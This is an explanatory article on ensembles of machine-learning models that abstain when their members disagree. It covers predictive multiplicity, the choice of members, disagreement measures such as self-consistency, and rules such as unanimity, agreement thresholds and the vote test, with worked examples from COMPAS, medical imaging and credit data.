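# Ensembles that abstain: deferring predictions when models disagree

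## Why equally accurate models disagree, and what abstaining changes

An ensemble that abstains runs several machine-learning models on the same case and gives a prediction only when enough of them agree. The remaining cases go to a person or another process. The method responds to the fact that two models trained in the same way, with the same measured accuracy, can still give different answers about the same patient or defendant.

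In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 models to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. They used the COMPAS data, a set of defendants' records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. Each model was a logistic regression (a simple model that turns a weighted sum of facts about a person into a probability) fitted to a different subsample of the training records. They then compared the models' predictions for people whose records were not used in training. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, while the models split evenly on another.

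Suppose an agency deploys just one of the 100 models. The first person's prediction is the same whichever model it chooses. The second person's prediction depends on which subsample trained the deployed model, but nobody can tell this from that model alone. The model gives each person the same answer every time, and its test accuracy is an average over everybody. Its probability for the second person might be near one half, which would be a hint, but that number also comes from a single training run. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two classifiers that give identical yes-or-no answers, although one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.

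The two defendants are extremes, chosen by Cooper and colleagues because the models' predictions were most consistent for one and least consistent for the other. The main text lists 100 models, as does Cooper's doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), but the notes on reproducing the figure mention 10. The example shows how much consistency can differ between two people, but not how common cases like the second defendant's are. In a larger experiment on the same data, 101 random forests, models that each combine many decision trees, split almost evenly on nearly a quarter of the test cases.

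### Where the disagreement comes from

A training pipeline is the full procedure for producing a model, including the data, the architecture and the random choices. Each pass through it is a training run, which produces a new model. Many of the random choices depend on a random seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models.

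Changing only the random seed can make equally accurate models disagree. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each pairing of a medical image collection with a network architecture, for a total of 1,000 models in the main experiments. Within each set of 50, the models differed only in the seed for the last layer's starting weights. The 50 models disagreed on 1.2% of cases for blood-cell images with one architecture, and on 50% for breast ultrasounds with another.

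By the study's main criterion, overlapping confidence intervals, all but two of the 1,000 models were indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their set. But the ultrasound test set holds only 156 images, so few that accuracies up to 16 percentage points apart counted as equal. A second test, which compares two models image by image, found differences between many more of the models. On abdominal CT scans with one architecture, only about 12% of the alternatives were indistinguishable from the best model on the test images. So some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in quality, and the 50% figure deserves more caution than the 1.2%.

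Models can also be equally accurate and still make conflicting predictions. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for a problem where almost equally good models make conflicting predictions. They build a toy case from 100 points in four groups of 25. A linear classifier can get at most 75 points right, and four different classifiers reach that score, each misclassifying a different group, so accuracy can't decide between them. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and for each of the 100 points, some pair disagrees.

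On a yes-or-no question, two models can differ only where one of them is wrong, so they can't disagree on more cases than their combined errors, which in the toy case is 25 plus 25. Accurate models therefore have little room to disagree, but models that predict reoffending make enough errors to disagree often. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but disagreed with it on over 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one near-best model gave a different answer from the best one. These are worst cases, found by deliberately searching all linear classifiers, and a handful of ordinary training runs may well show less disagreement.

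### Voting, abstaining, and how to count the result

Suppose a hospital trains five models to look for tumours in scans, each with a different seed. Together the models are an ensemble, and each model is a member. If four members predict "tumour" for a scan, the vote share of that answer is 80%. Under majority voting, the ensemble outputs "tumour", as it would if only three members had predicted it.

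Voting alone moves the arbitrariness from the choice of model to the choice of ensemble. Cooper and colleagues point out that an ensemble of 101 models can split 51 to 50, and adding two more models might flip the majority.

An ensemble abstains when it gives no prediction, and defers when it passes the abstained case on, for instance to a radiologist. Under the unanimity rule, the strictest way to decide when to abstain, the hospital's ensemble predicts only if all five members give the same answer. If they agree on 800 of 1,000 scans, coverage, the share of cases that receive a prediction, is 80%, and the abstention rate is 20%. If 40 of those 800 predictions are wrong, the selective error, which is the error rate among cases that receive a prediction, is 5%. Selective error means little without coverage, since an ensemble that answers only the ten easiest scans in a thousand may make no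 errors.

### Stable and correct are different properties

A prediction is stable if other runs of the pipeline would also have given it, and correct if it matches the truth. Anyone can check stability by training more models, but checking correctness takes outside knowledge. Here are the hospital's 1,000 scans again (the numbers are invented), sorted by whether the five members agree and whether the one model the hospital would otherwise have deployed is right.

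| | Single model correct | Single model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable: all five members agree | 760 scans. The ensemble gives the same right answer. | 40 scans. The ensemble gives the same wrong answer. |
| Unstable: the members disagree | 110 scans. The ensemble abstains and gives up a right answer. | 90 scans. The ensemble abstains and avoids an error. |

The single model is wrong on 130 scans, or 13%, while the ensemble has a selective error of 5%. All of that gain comes from the bottom row, where abstaining removes 90 errors but also 110 right answers, which somebody now has to produce by other means. Abstaining cannot remove the 40 shared errors at the top right, because the votes on those scans look the same as the votes on the 760 correctly classified scans beside them.

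On a census dataset where the task is to predict income, Cooper and colleagues measured an error rate of about 40% on the cases their ensemble of random forests set aside, compared with 8% on the cases it accepted and 17% for single models across all cases. The ensemble did set aside harder cases, but about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right.

The COMPAS results are less encouraging. An ensemble of 101 logistic regressions, with a rule that in effect required at least 87 of them to agree, abstained on about 23% of people, and error fell from 33% to between 28% and 29%. Per 100 people, that means about 33 wrong predictions before and about 22 among the 77 people who still received one. Roughly two thirds of the errors therefore remained, and nearly all the models agreed on them.

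The usual statistical account divides error into noise, bias and variance. Noise comes from things the records do not contain, such as some of what determines whether a person reoffends. Bias, in the statistical sense, comes from using a kind of model too crude for the task. Only variance changes from one run to the next, so only variance produces disagreement. Lockfisch and colleagues saw the same limit in chest X-rays, where their ensembles became more stable but kept a block of consistently wrong answers.

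### Two older ideas behind the method

The option to decline is much older than these ensembles. The pattern recognition researcher C. K. Chow proposed it in 1957 and set out the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule in terms of error. A case is rejected when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds a limit, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. If an error is ten times as bad, the limit is 10%. Chow's rule needs no second model, but it does need the true probability of each answer. When the probabilities are faulty estimates, as they usually are in practice, the rule no longer guarantees the best trade-off.

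Ensembles come from a different line of work, which aimed to improve every prediction without withholding any. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, drew repeated samples with replacement from one training set, each as large as the original, grew a decision tree on each, and let the trees vote. On a simulated benchmark whose lowest possible error is 14%, voting among 50 trees cut the error from 29.1% to 19.3%. Across eleven datasets, the reductions ranged from 6% to 77%. The gain depends on instability, meaning how much the model changes when the data are resampled. If the model hardly changes, voting helps little and can even do slight harm.

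A calculation in the paper shows how voting can help or hurt. Suppose 90% of cases of a certain kind belong to class 1, and a pipeline answers "class 1" for them in 60% of its runs. A single model is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A vote over very many runs always returns the mode prediction, the answer the pipeline gives most often, and is right with probability 0.90. If the pipeline instead answers "class 1" in only 40% of runs, a single model is right with probability 0.42 and the vote with probability 0.10. This is why Breiman warned that voting can turn poor classifiers into worse ones.

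Cooper and colleagues combine the two ideas by keeping Breiman's resampled members and adding the option to abstain when the members disagree. The ideas don't fit together perfectly, because Chow's threshold applies to the probability that an answer is right, while the ensemble measures only how often its own pipeline gives that answer. In Breiman's example, the first is 90% and the second is 60%. In the toy problem of Marx and colleagues, each of the 100 points gets three right votes and one wrong vote, so a majority vote of the four classifiers is correct everywhere, but the unanimity rule would abstain on every point. On the COMPAS data, agreement is instead higher than accuracy. At least 87 of the 101 members agree on each accepted prediction, yet more than a quarter of those predictions are wrong.

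### What a builder has to settle

Someone who wants to build such a system meets the following questions, roughly in this order.

1. What should differ between the members (seeds, training data, architecture), and how should the builder measure their disagreement? Members that differ only in their seeds cannot reveal how much the answer depends on the data.
2. How much agreement is enough for a prediction? Unanimity is the simplest answer and often an expensive one.
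3. How many members does the ensemble need? Under the unanimity rule each extra member is one more possible veto, so the second and third questions hang together.
4. Has the arbitrariness gone? A second ensemble from the same pipeline should give the same answers on the cases that both accept.
5. Where should the threshold lie, given that a stricter one costs coverage?
6. Which errors do all the members share, and what evidence from outside the ensemble could expose them?
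7. Who or what receives the abstained cases, and does that person or process do better on them than the majority vote would have done?

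## Choosing the members and measuring their disagreement

An ensemble's disagreement reflects only what its builder varies between members. If a hundred logistic regressions share the same training data and a deterministic fitting method, and differ only in their seeds, they make identical predictions and the ensemble never abstains. This agreement isn't evidence that the predictions are stable, because nothing that affects them was varied. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, fitted such a model 100 times in a simulation, using a new set of 500 records each time. For people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the central 95% of the predictions typically spanned 26 percentage points.

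The builder therefore has to decide which choices in the pipeline are arbitrary. As Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) explain in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, the mode prediction depends on which seeds, training sets and architectures the builder allows, so it may change for the same person if the builder varies something else.

| What differs between members | Arbitrary choice it exposes | Cost | What it misses |
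|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting weights, order of the training examples | One training run per member, on all the data | Dependence on the data; everything, if training is deterministic |
| Resampled training data | Which records happened to end up in the dataset | One run per member, with fewer distinct records and fresh tuning each time | Faults that run through the whole dataset |
| One training example left out | Whether one particular record was in the dataset | One run per member, on nearly all the data | Most of the difference between one whole dataset and another |
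| Architecture | The developer's choice of model type | Separate design and tuning for each type | Seeds and data, unless these vary too |

### What each kind of variation brings out

What a random seed controls varies between studies. Miller and Blume's seeds set all of a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Lockfisch and colleagues' seeds set only the last layer's starting weights, because the other layers came from networks already trained on general photographs. Researchers who train an ensemble with different seeds should report what the seeds controlled.

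Each new seed normally takes a full training run, but there are ways to get members with less computation. Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the Ensemble*, compared several methods, using 20 members each time and photographs in 100 categories. Training the members separately took 20 runs, while saving 20 snapshots of a single network during one longer run took the equivalent of two. When they retrained each ensemble as new data arrived, the old and new versions agreed 84% of the time for separately trained members and 77% for snapshots. A mixture of the better snapshots from several runs reached 85% and took the equivalent of four runs.

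Those ensembles always made a prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how well snapshots would work in an ensemble that abstains. Snapshots from one run share their starting weights and much of their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what an independent run would predict.

Black and colleagues trained neural networks on seven datasets, changing only the random seed in one experiment and leaving out one training record per model in the other. For each tabular dataset, they compared 24 models and counted the test cases on which at least two disagreed. On German credit records, a small dataset of 800 people, models disagreed on 57% of cases when the seed changed and 26% when one record was left out. On census income data, the figures were 8.7% and 6.3%. Changing the seed produced more disagreement on six of the seven datasets. The exception was a set of colon tissue images,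 where ten models disagreed on 3.7% of cases with new seeds and 4.2% with one record left out.

The presence of one stranger's record in the file can decide whether someone counts as a good credit risk. Removing one record is a useful test if the concern is the effect of a single record, but it is a poor substitute for resampling because it keeps all the others.

There is less evidence on architectures. Miller and Blume cite a 2026 study of deep vein thrombosis by Yusufujiang and colleagues, in which models that used different approaches but performed similarly overall gave the same patient very different risk estimates. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small version of one architecture with a larger one, accuracy on chest X-rays barely changed, but about 5% of cases switched between unanimous and disputed. That comparison doesn't measure how many diagnoses changed.

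Mixing architectures also makes the votes harder to interpret. The vote share now estimates how often an answer would come up if the developer picked an architecture at random and then trained it, rather than how often one pipeline gives that answer. That random pick may not resemble a choice anyone would make. And if one architecture is clearly worse than the others, its members will often disagree with the rest, and under the unanimity rule each disagreement forces an abstention. Developers should therefore check that the architectures are about equally accurate before mixing them.

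### Seeds or resampled data

Medical statisticians and deep-learning researchers have given opposite advice on resampling. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, advise developers of clinical models to draw at least 200 bootstrap samples and build a new model on each. In one of their simulations, models trained on 100 records estimated a person's risk at anywhere from 14% to 85%, when the true risk was about 50%.

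Riley and Collins use the 200 models only to check the predictions of the finished model that will be used on patients, and the 200 don't vote. Their advice therefore applies only partly to voting ensembles, but the requirement that each resample go through every step of model building, including tuning and variable selection, applies fully. Riley and Collins built random forests to predict death after a heart attack from the records of 752 patients. With one set of options, the bootstrap models' predicted risks differed from the original model's by 1.9 percentage points on average. When the procedure also set aside 300 of the patients to recalibrate the forest, the average difference rose to 4.5 points. This increase would not have shown up if the bootstrap models had skipped the split.

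Deep-learning researchers mostly avoided resampling. In 2017 Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell reported that networks trained on the full dataset, with different starting weights and data orders, performed better than networks trained on resamples. Wang et al. and Lockfisch et al. both cite this result. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct records, which hurts a model that needs a lot of data. Lockfisch et al. add that resampling is resource-intensive and that medical datasets often hold few examples of a rare condition.

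I think much of this dispute comes from different aims. Riley and Collins wanted to know how much a model would have changed if the dataset had contained other patients. The 2017 result concerns which members perform best together, and members can perform very well together without showing how much they all depend on the same data.

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) made several randomly reweighted copies of a training set and trained several networks with different seeds on each copy. They then split the variation in the predicted probabilities into a part due to seeds and a part due to data. On four image and text tasks, the data part was between 0.21 and 0.55 times the size of the seed part, so an ensemble that varies only the seeds would miss very roughly a sixth to a third of the total. The ratio was highest for the smallest dataset, 900 images of skin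 lesions, but it was nearly as high for ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs, so dataset size can't be the whole explanation.

Miller and Blume's simulation suggests the opposite. They trained two neural networks on 500 records and measured how much the predictions varied for people at 40% to 50% risk. The predictions spanned 39 and 49 percentage points across new training sets, and 11 and 14 points across seeds. Miller and Blume call the two sources of variation comparable, but by these figures the spread across training sets was about three and a half times as large. With 5,000 records, it fell to between 13 and 15 points.

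Neither varying the seed nor resampling the training data is better in general. For deep networks trained on large collections of images or text, varying the seed is a sensible place to start. Resampling matters more for small tables of patient records, and new seeds have no effect on a deterministic model. A builder who is unsure can run a small version of Jain and Bates's experiment with five resamples and five seeds for each, which takes 25 training runs.

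It is also possible to vary both at once. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, give each member its own seed and its own subsample of the records, and average the members' outputs. They prove that with enough members, two ensembles built this way from the same dataset will rarely differ by much, whatever the learning method, provided its outputs lie between 0 and 1. For a single case, the number of members V is large enough if

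V ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε² × (4v² + 2ε/3).

Here ε is the difference the builder wants to avoid, δ is the acceptable chance of a difference at least that large, and v² is the variance of a single member's output, which can't exceed 1/4. Keeping the chance that two ensembles differ by 0.1 or more to at most 10% requires 320 members in the worst case. Williams and Schuler expect that far fewer will usually be enough.

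The guarantee covers vote shares too, since a vote is an output of 0 or 1. But a vote share of 51% can still become 49% in the next ensemble. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed dataset. Both ensembles draw their subsamples from the same records, so they can agree closely and still both change if somebody collects the data again.

### Putting a number on disagreement

Cooper and colleagues define self-consistency as the probability that two models from the same pipeline agree on a given case. To estimate it for a yes-or-no question, train B models and count the votes for each answer, B0 and B1. There are B(B − 1)/2 pairs of models, and B0 × B1 of them disagree, so

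self-consistency = 1 − 2·B0·B1 / (B(B − 1)).

Suppose ten models split 7 to 3. Of the 45 pairs of models, 21 disagree and 24 agree, so the self-consistency is 24/45, or 0.533. That is lower than a 70% vote share might suggest, and close to the minimum of 0.444, which occurs when the models split 5 to 5 and 20 pairs agree.

Lockfisch and colleagues correct for this minimum with a score they call adjusted pairwise prediction agreement. It subtracts the minimum and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1:

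(0.533 − 0.444) / (1 − 0.444) = 0.16.

With two possible answers and an even number of models, the adjusted score is the square of the winning margin. Here the leading answer is ahead by four votes out of ten, so the score is 0.4² = 0.16. A split of 9 to 1 scores 0.8² = 0.64.

The correction matters most when questions have different numbers of answers. With three answers, ten models disagree most when they split 4, 3 and 3, which leaves 12 of the 45 pairs in agreement, or 0.267. A raw agreement of 0.5 is well above that minimum, but it is nearly the worst possible result on a two-answer question. The adjusted score still depends somewhat on the number of models. If ten models answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, their adjusted score would average 0.1, only slightly below the 0.16 in the example. With 50 models, the average would be 0.02.

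Miller and Blume's "decision flip rate" is one minus self-consistency. They also report the spread of the predicted risks, which can be wide even when the decision rarely flips. In data on heart-attack patients, their neural networks' estimates varied most for patients at high risk. Much of that variation lay well above the decision threshold of 7% risk and so didn't change the decision. The flip rate is the right measure for an ensemble that votes, but a doctor who reads the percentage also needs to know the spread.

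A third measure is the share of cases on which at least two models disagree. It is easy to explain, but it depends heavily on the number of models. Suppose each training run has a 2% chance of giving the minority answer for a certain patient. Two models then have a 3.9% chance of disagreeing about that patient. The chance of at least one disagreement is 18% among ten models, 64% among 50 and 87% among 100, because adding a model can create a disagreement but cannot remove one. Average pairwise disagreement stays at 3.9% in expectation however many models the builder trains, and extra models only make the estimate more precise.

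This is how at least one of Lockfisch and colleagues' 50 breast-ultrasound models could disagree with the others on 50% of the images, although two models picked at random agreed on 89%. It also means Black and colleagues' figures for tabular data, which come from 24 models, aren't comparable with their figures for images, which come from ten. Papers that report the share of cases with any disagreement should also give the number of models.

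### Agreeing on the right answer

None of these measures uses the true answer. A pipeline that predicts "no tumour" for every scan has perfect self-consistency, and a builder can raise consistency just by fixing the seed. Wang and colleagues therefore define a second measure, correct-consistency, as the share of cases that two models both get right.

They compared successive versions of a model, retrained as its training data grew, on two tasks with ten categories each. One task was sorting questions from Yahoo by topic, and the other was sorting photographs.

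| | Yahoo questions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.7% | 85.8% |
| Consistency: both versions give the same answer | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| Correct-consistency: both versions are right | 60.4% | 79.9% |
| Both versions give the same wrong answer | 28.1% | 5.5% |

The question model is more consistent, but its two versions make the same mistake on more than a quarter of the questions (the last row, which is the difference between the two rows above it).

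Accuracy limits correct-consistency. If two models are right on shares a and b of the cases, both are right on at most the smaller share and at least a + b − 1. At the accuracies in the table, correct-consistency is at most 63.7% for the questions and at least 71.7% for the photographs. Greater consistency couldn't close that gap unless the question model also became more accurate.

Voting can increase how often two versions of a model give the same wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced one question model with a majority vote of 20 separately trained ones, consistency rose from 88.5% to 92.6% and correct-consistency from 60.4% to 62.5%. The share of questions with the same wrong answer from both versions also rose, from 28.1% to 30.0%, which accounts for nearly half of the gain in consistency.

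Correct-consistency requires the true answers, so a builder can compute it on a labelled test set but not for a new patient. Disagreement between models can be measured without labels, but it doesn't always match the error rate. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Jiang and colleagues that, for well-calibrated ensembles, the average disagreement between two models roughly equals their error rate. This nearly holds for one architecture on the breast ultrasounds, where two models disagree on 10.6% of images and the average error is 11.5%. On chest X-rays, however, two models with the same architecture disagree on only 2.7% of cases, while even the most accurate of the 50 is wrong on 16.4%.

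## Choosing the rule that decides when to abstain

Besides a way to measure disagreement, an ensemble needs a rule that turns its members' votes into a prediction or an abstention. The three main rules are the unanimity rule, the agreement threshold and the vote test. All three use the same vote counts, so a builder can switch between them without retraining any models. They differ in how large a minority the ensemble may overrule and in what they guarantee.

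### Unanimity and the agreement threshold

The unanimity rule predicts only if every member gives the same answer. It has nothing to tune and works for any number of possible answers. Lockfisch and colleagues applied it to ensembles of two, five and ten members. They call the rule "intentionally simple" and add that the vote test may be better suited to deployment.

Requiring unanimity lowers coverage, because a single dissenter blocks the prediction. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four language models answered olympiad problems. All four agreed on 53% of them, and 92.5% of those answers were right. Accepting answers with at least three votes raised coverage to 72% and lowered accuracy on the accepted problems to 88.8%.

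The agreement threshold tolerates a fixed amount of dissent. Cooper and colleagues give the procedure for yes-or-no questions as their Algorithm 1:

1. Choose the number of members, B, and a minimum self-consistency, κ, between 0.5 and 1.
2. Draw B bootstrap samples from the training data and train one model on each.
3. Collect the B answers for the new case and compute their self-consistency, the share of pairs of members that agree.
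4. If the result is at least κ, give the majority answer. Otherwise abstain.

Setting κ to 1 gives the unanimity rule. Setting it to 0.5 comes close to plain majority voting, although an ensemble of 101 members would still abstain if more than 45 dissented.

Cooper and colleagues use 101 members and a κ of 0.75 in their experiments, and say that the right value depends on the task. The 101 members form 5,050 pairs, and self-consistency is the share of pairs that agree. If 14 members dissent, 14 × 87 = 1,218 pairs disagree, and self-consistency is 0.759. If 15 dissent, 1,290 pairs disagree, and it falls to 0.745, which is below κ. The ensemble therefore predicts only when at most 14 members dissent.

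A self-consistency of 0.75 corresponds to a vote share of about 86%, so it is a much stricter threshold than a 75% vote. In a large ensemble, a 75% vote share corresponds to a self-consistency of about 0.625. The three-out-of-four rule for the panel of language models uses vote share, and a three-to-one split has a self-consistency of 0.5. Anyone who reports a threshold should say whether it applies to vote share or self-consistency.

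Two ensembles from the same pipeline can make different decisions about the same case under Algorithm 1. Each estimates self-consistency from its B members, so if the pipeline's true self-consistency for that case is close to κ, one ensemble may predict while the other abstains.

### The vote test

Black and colleagues designed the vote test to find the mode prediction, the answer that the pipeline gives most often. The members are a sample of the pipeline's possible runs, much as the people in an opinion poll are a sample of voters. The ensemble predicts only if the leading answer is too far ahead for luck to be a plausible explanation. The procedure is as follows:

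1. Choose α, the acceptable probability of contradicting the mode prediction. A common value is 0.05.
2. Train n members in independent runs of the pipeline.
3. Count the votes for the new case. Call the leading answer's votes nA and the runner-up's votes nB, and ignore all the others.
4. Compute the p-value, which is the probability that nA + nB tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as nA to nB, in either direction.
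5. If the p-value is at most α, give the leading answer. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose ten members split 9 to 1. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten coin tosses, 22 split 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 in either direction, so the p-value is 22/1,024, or 0.021, and the ensemble predicts. For a split of 8 to 2, the p-value is 112/1,024, or 0.109, and the ensemble abstains.

Black and colleagues prove that, for every case, a newly trained ensemble has a probability of at most α of giving a prediction that contradicts the mode prediction. The proof uses a theorem from Hung and Fithian's *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (2016). Hung and Fithian's main example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had 31% and Ted Cruz 24%. They discard the other candidates' votes and compare Trump's 276 with Cruz's 214, which gives a p-value of 0.006. They conclude that Trump really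 was ahead, although fewer than a third of the respondents had chosen him.

The two-sided test already allows for the luck that the leader in a poll has probably had, and for the fact that Cruz would have been tested instead if Cruz had come first. Suppose "yes" is the mode prediction but "no" leads in the sample. A large lead for "no" is most likely if the pipeline gives both answers equally often, since any true advantage for "yes" makes it rarer. In that case "no" leads in half of all samples, so a lead of the observed size or more is twice as common among the samples where "no" leads as among all samples. Doubling the one-sided probability gives exactly the two-sided p-value, so when the wrong answer leads, it passes the test with probability at most α.

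With more than two answers, any trailing answer might be the mode prediction, so the leader should beat each of them. Hung and Fithian prove that the comparison with the runner-up always has the largest p-value. A leader that passes this comparison also passes all the others, so no further correction is necessary.

An error also requires the mode prediction to lose the vote. With k possible answers, it wins with probability at least 1/k, so the overall error rate is at most α(1 − 1/k). On a yes-or-no question with α = 0.05, the ensemble's answer therefore differs from the mode prediction at most 2.5% of the time.

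### What the guarantee covers

The proof by Black and colleagues limits the probability that the ensemble both makes a prediction and contradicts the mode prediction. They describe the theorem as a limit on how often the ensemble contradicts the mode prediction when it does not abstain, but that rate can be much higher if the ensemble abstains often.

If the pipeline answers "yes" for a case in 51% of runs, at least nine members of a ten-member ensemble will agree only about 2.2% of the time, and 42% of those agreements will be on "no". The probability of predicting "no" is therefore 0.9%, well within the guarantee, but any prediction made for this case is not much better than a coin toss at identifying the mode. Over a whole test set, the share of accepted predictions that contradict the mode prediction is at most about α divided by coverage. With α = 0.05, this limit is 5.3% when coverage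 is 95%, but 25% when coverage is 20%.

Black and colleagues also show that if the average abstention rate is at most β, two ensembles from the same pipeline differ on at most a fraction 2(α + β) of cases. The two agree if both give the mode prediction, so they can differ only if at least one abstains or contradicts the mode prediction. Each ensemble abstains with probability at most β and contradicts the mode prediction with probability at most α. Adding these probabilities for both ensembles gives 2(α + β).

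With α = 0.05 and β = 0.04, the limit is 18%. That seems high for a method meant to produce consistency, partly because it counts a case as a disagreement when one ensemble predicts and the other abstains. For cases where both ensembles predict but give different answers, the same argument gives a limit of 2α, or 10%. Lowering α alone can't tighten the first limit much, because with the same members, a stricter test makes the ensembles abstain more often, which raises β.

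Cooper and colleagues do the opposite and count an abstention as agreeing with every answer. By that definition, allowing abstention can never lower self-consistency, and an ensemble that always abstains is perfectly self-consistent. Consistency figures computed under the two conventions aren't comparable.

Both of the vote test's guarantees assume that the members are independent runs of the pipeline, which rules out snapshots from one training run. Models trained on resamples of one dataset meet this assumption only if that dataset is treated as fixed.

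### How many votes each rule requires

The table shows the smallest winning vote on a yes-or-no question under each rule, with κ = 0.75 for the agreement threshold and α = 0.05 for the vote test.

| Members | Unanimity rule | Agreement threshold | Vote test | p-value of that vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | No result is enough | 0.0625 for 5 to 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 0.035 |
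| 20 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 100 | 86 | 61 | 0.035 |
| 101 | 101 | 87 | 61 | 0.046 |

With five members, the vote test abstains on every input at the usual α of 0.05. Even a unanimous vote fails the test, because five coin tosses all land the same way with probability 2/32, or 0.0625. Black and colleagues had this problem with their own five-member ensembles and advise raising α when there are few members. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend considering the vote test, but they could not have used it at the usual α with their ensembles of two and five members.

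A sixth member would be enough, since a vote of 6 to 0 has a p-value of 0.031. Hung and Fithian note that the builder can also double α on a yes-or-no question, because the probability of contradicting the mode prediction is then at most half of α. At α = 0.10 that limit is 5%, and a vote of 5 to 0 passes. The pipeline gives the answer that isn't the mode in at most half of its runs, so the probability that all five members give it is at most 1/32, or 3.1%, which is within that limit.

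By the same reasoning, if a rule requires k votes out of n on a yes-or-no question, the probability of contradicting the mode prediction is at most the probability of getting k or more heads in n fair coin tosses. For unanimity, this limit is 25% with two members and 0.1% with ten. For 87 votes out of 101, it is less than one in a trillion. An ensemble that meets Cooper and colleagues' threshold has therefore almost certainly identified the mode prediction, and requiring more than 61 votes serves some other purpose.

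The vote test can be far more permissive when there are more than two answers. Suppose 20 members give ten votes to one answer, two votes each to four others and one vote each to two more. The test compares the top two counts, 10 and 2, and gives a p-value of 0.039, so the ensemble predicts even though half of its members voted for something else and two members picked at random agree only 26% of the time.

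This form of the vote test uses all n votes at once. *BARS* (2026) describes a related sequential method that samples answers within a fixed budget and can answer, stop early or refuse.

### Voting over single models or over ensembles

Algorithm 1 does not specify what counts as a member of the ensemble. In what Cooper and colleagues call simple ensembling, each member is one ordinary model, such as a decision tree or a logistic regression. This can lead to many abstentions. With random forests as members and a κ of 0.75, the ensemble would abstain on almost half of the people in the COMPAS data.

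Super ensembling is their attempt to abstain less. Each member is itself an ensemble, built in the following steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from the training data.
2. Resample that sample several times and train a model on each new sample.
3. Let these models vote, and use the majority answer as the member's single vote, with no option to abstain.

Algorithm 1 then counts the members' votes and applies κ as before.

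The inner votes remove much of the disagreement before the outer vote. Suppose a pipeline predicts "yes" for a certain person in 65% of its runs. A majority vote of 101 independent runs would predict "yes" more than 99% of the time, so if each member of the ensemble were such a vote, nearly all the members would agree. The effect is weaker in super ensembling because the models inside one member all derive from the same bootstrap sample and share its peculiarities.

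Cooper and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets, with 101 ensemble members and a κ of 0.75. They used random forests for census income and mortgages, and logistic regressions for COMPAS. The ensemble figures cover only accepted cases.

| Data and measure | Single models | Simple ensembling | Super ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, error rate | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| COMPAS, false positives, non-white defendants | 14.7% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
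| COMPAS, false positives, white defendants | 12.6% | 8.4% | 11.1% |
| New York mortgages, false negatives, Hispanic or Latino applicants | 10.1% | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| New York mortgages, false negatives, other applicants | 9.4% | 2.2% | 5.8% |

Super ensembling has higher error in every row, but it also predicts on many of the harder cases where simple ensembling abstains, so the table doesn't show that it does worse on the same people. On the census data, simple ensembling abstained especially often on men, while super ensembling abstained less overall and more evenly between men and women.

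The other drawback is the amount of computation. If each of 101 members contained 101 models, the builder would have to train 10,201 models. According to Cooper and colleagues, the computation takes under an hour for the common fairness datasets, where the models are small. Training that many deep networks is rarely realistic.

### One vote under each rule

Suppose an ensemble of 101 members votes 65 to 36 that a defendant will reoffend.

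| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65 is more than 36 | Predicts |
| Vote test, α = 0.05 | p-value of about 0.005 | Predicts |
| Agreement threshold, κ = 0.75 | Self-consistency of 0.537 | Abstains |
| Unanimity rule | 36 dissenters | Abstains |

None of these results is close to its cutoff. The p-value is a tenth of the limit, while the self-consistency is barely above its lowest possible value, 0.495. Both calculations are also right about the pipeline. It favours "will reoffend", probably in 55% to 73% of its runs, and two single models trained by the agency would disagree about this defendant roughly 46% of the time.

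### Can a reliable mode prediction still be arbitrary?

Cooper and colleagues object that the vote test doesn't remove the kind of arbitrariness they care about. An ensemble can have "a reliable main prediction that is still effectively arbitrary", where the main prediction is the most common one among its members. Training more members makes it clearer which answer is ahead, but it doesn't widen the lead. A vote of 5,100 to 4,900 passes the test at α = 0.05, so a defendant with that vote gets a prediction even though nearly half of the pipeline's runs would have given the opposite one.

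The objection concerns cases like the 65 to 36 vote, where the majority is modest. It doesn't apply to even splits, like the one for the second defendant at the start, because the vote test abstains on those too.

Black and colleagues stated their aim before this criticism appeared, and it works as a reply. They distinguish preventing inconsistent predictions from abstaining on uncertain ones, and say their goal is to predict the mode. By that standard, the ensemble handles the defendant well. If the pipeline's true vote share is about 64%, another ensemble of 101 members would give the same prediction a little over 80% of the time, abstain nearly all the rest of the time, and almost never predict the opposite. This largely resolves the original complaint about single models, which was that the defendant's prediction depended on which one the agency happened to deploy.

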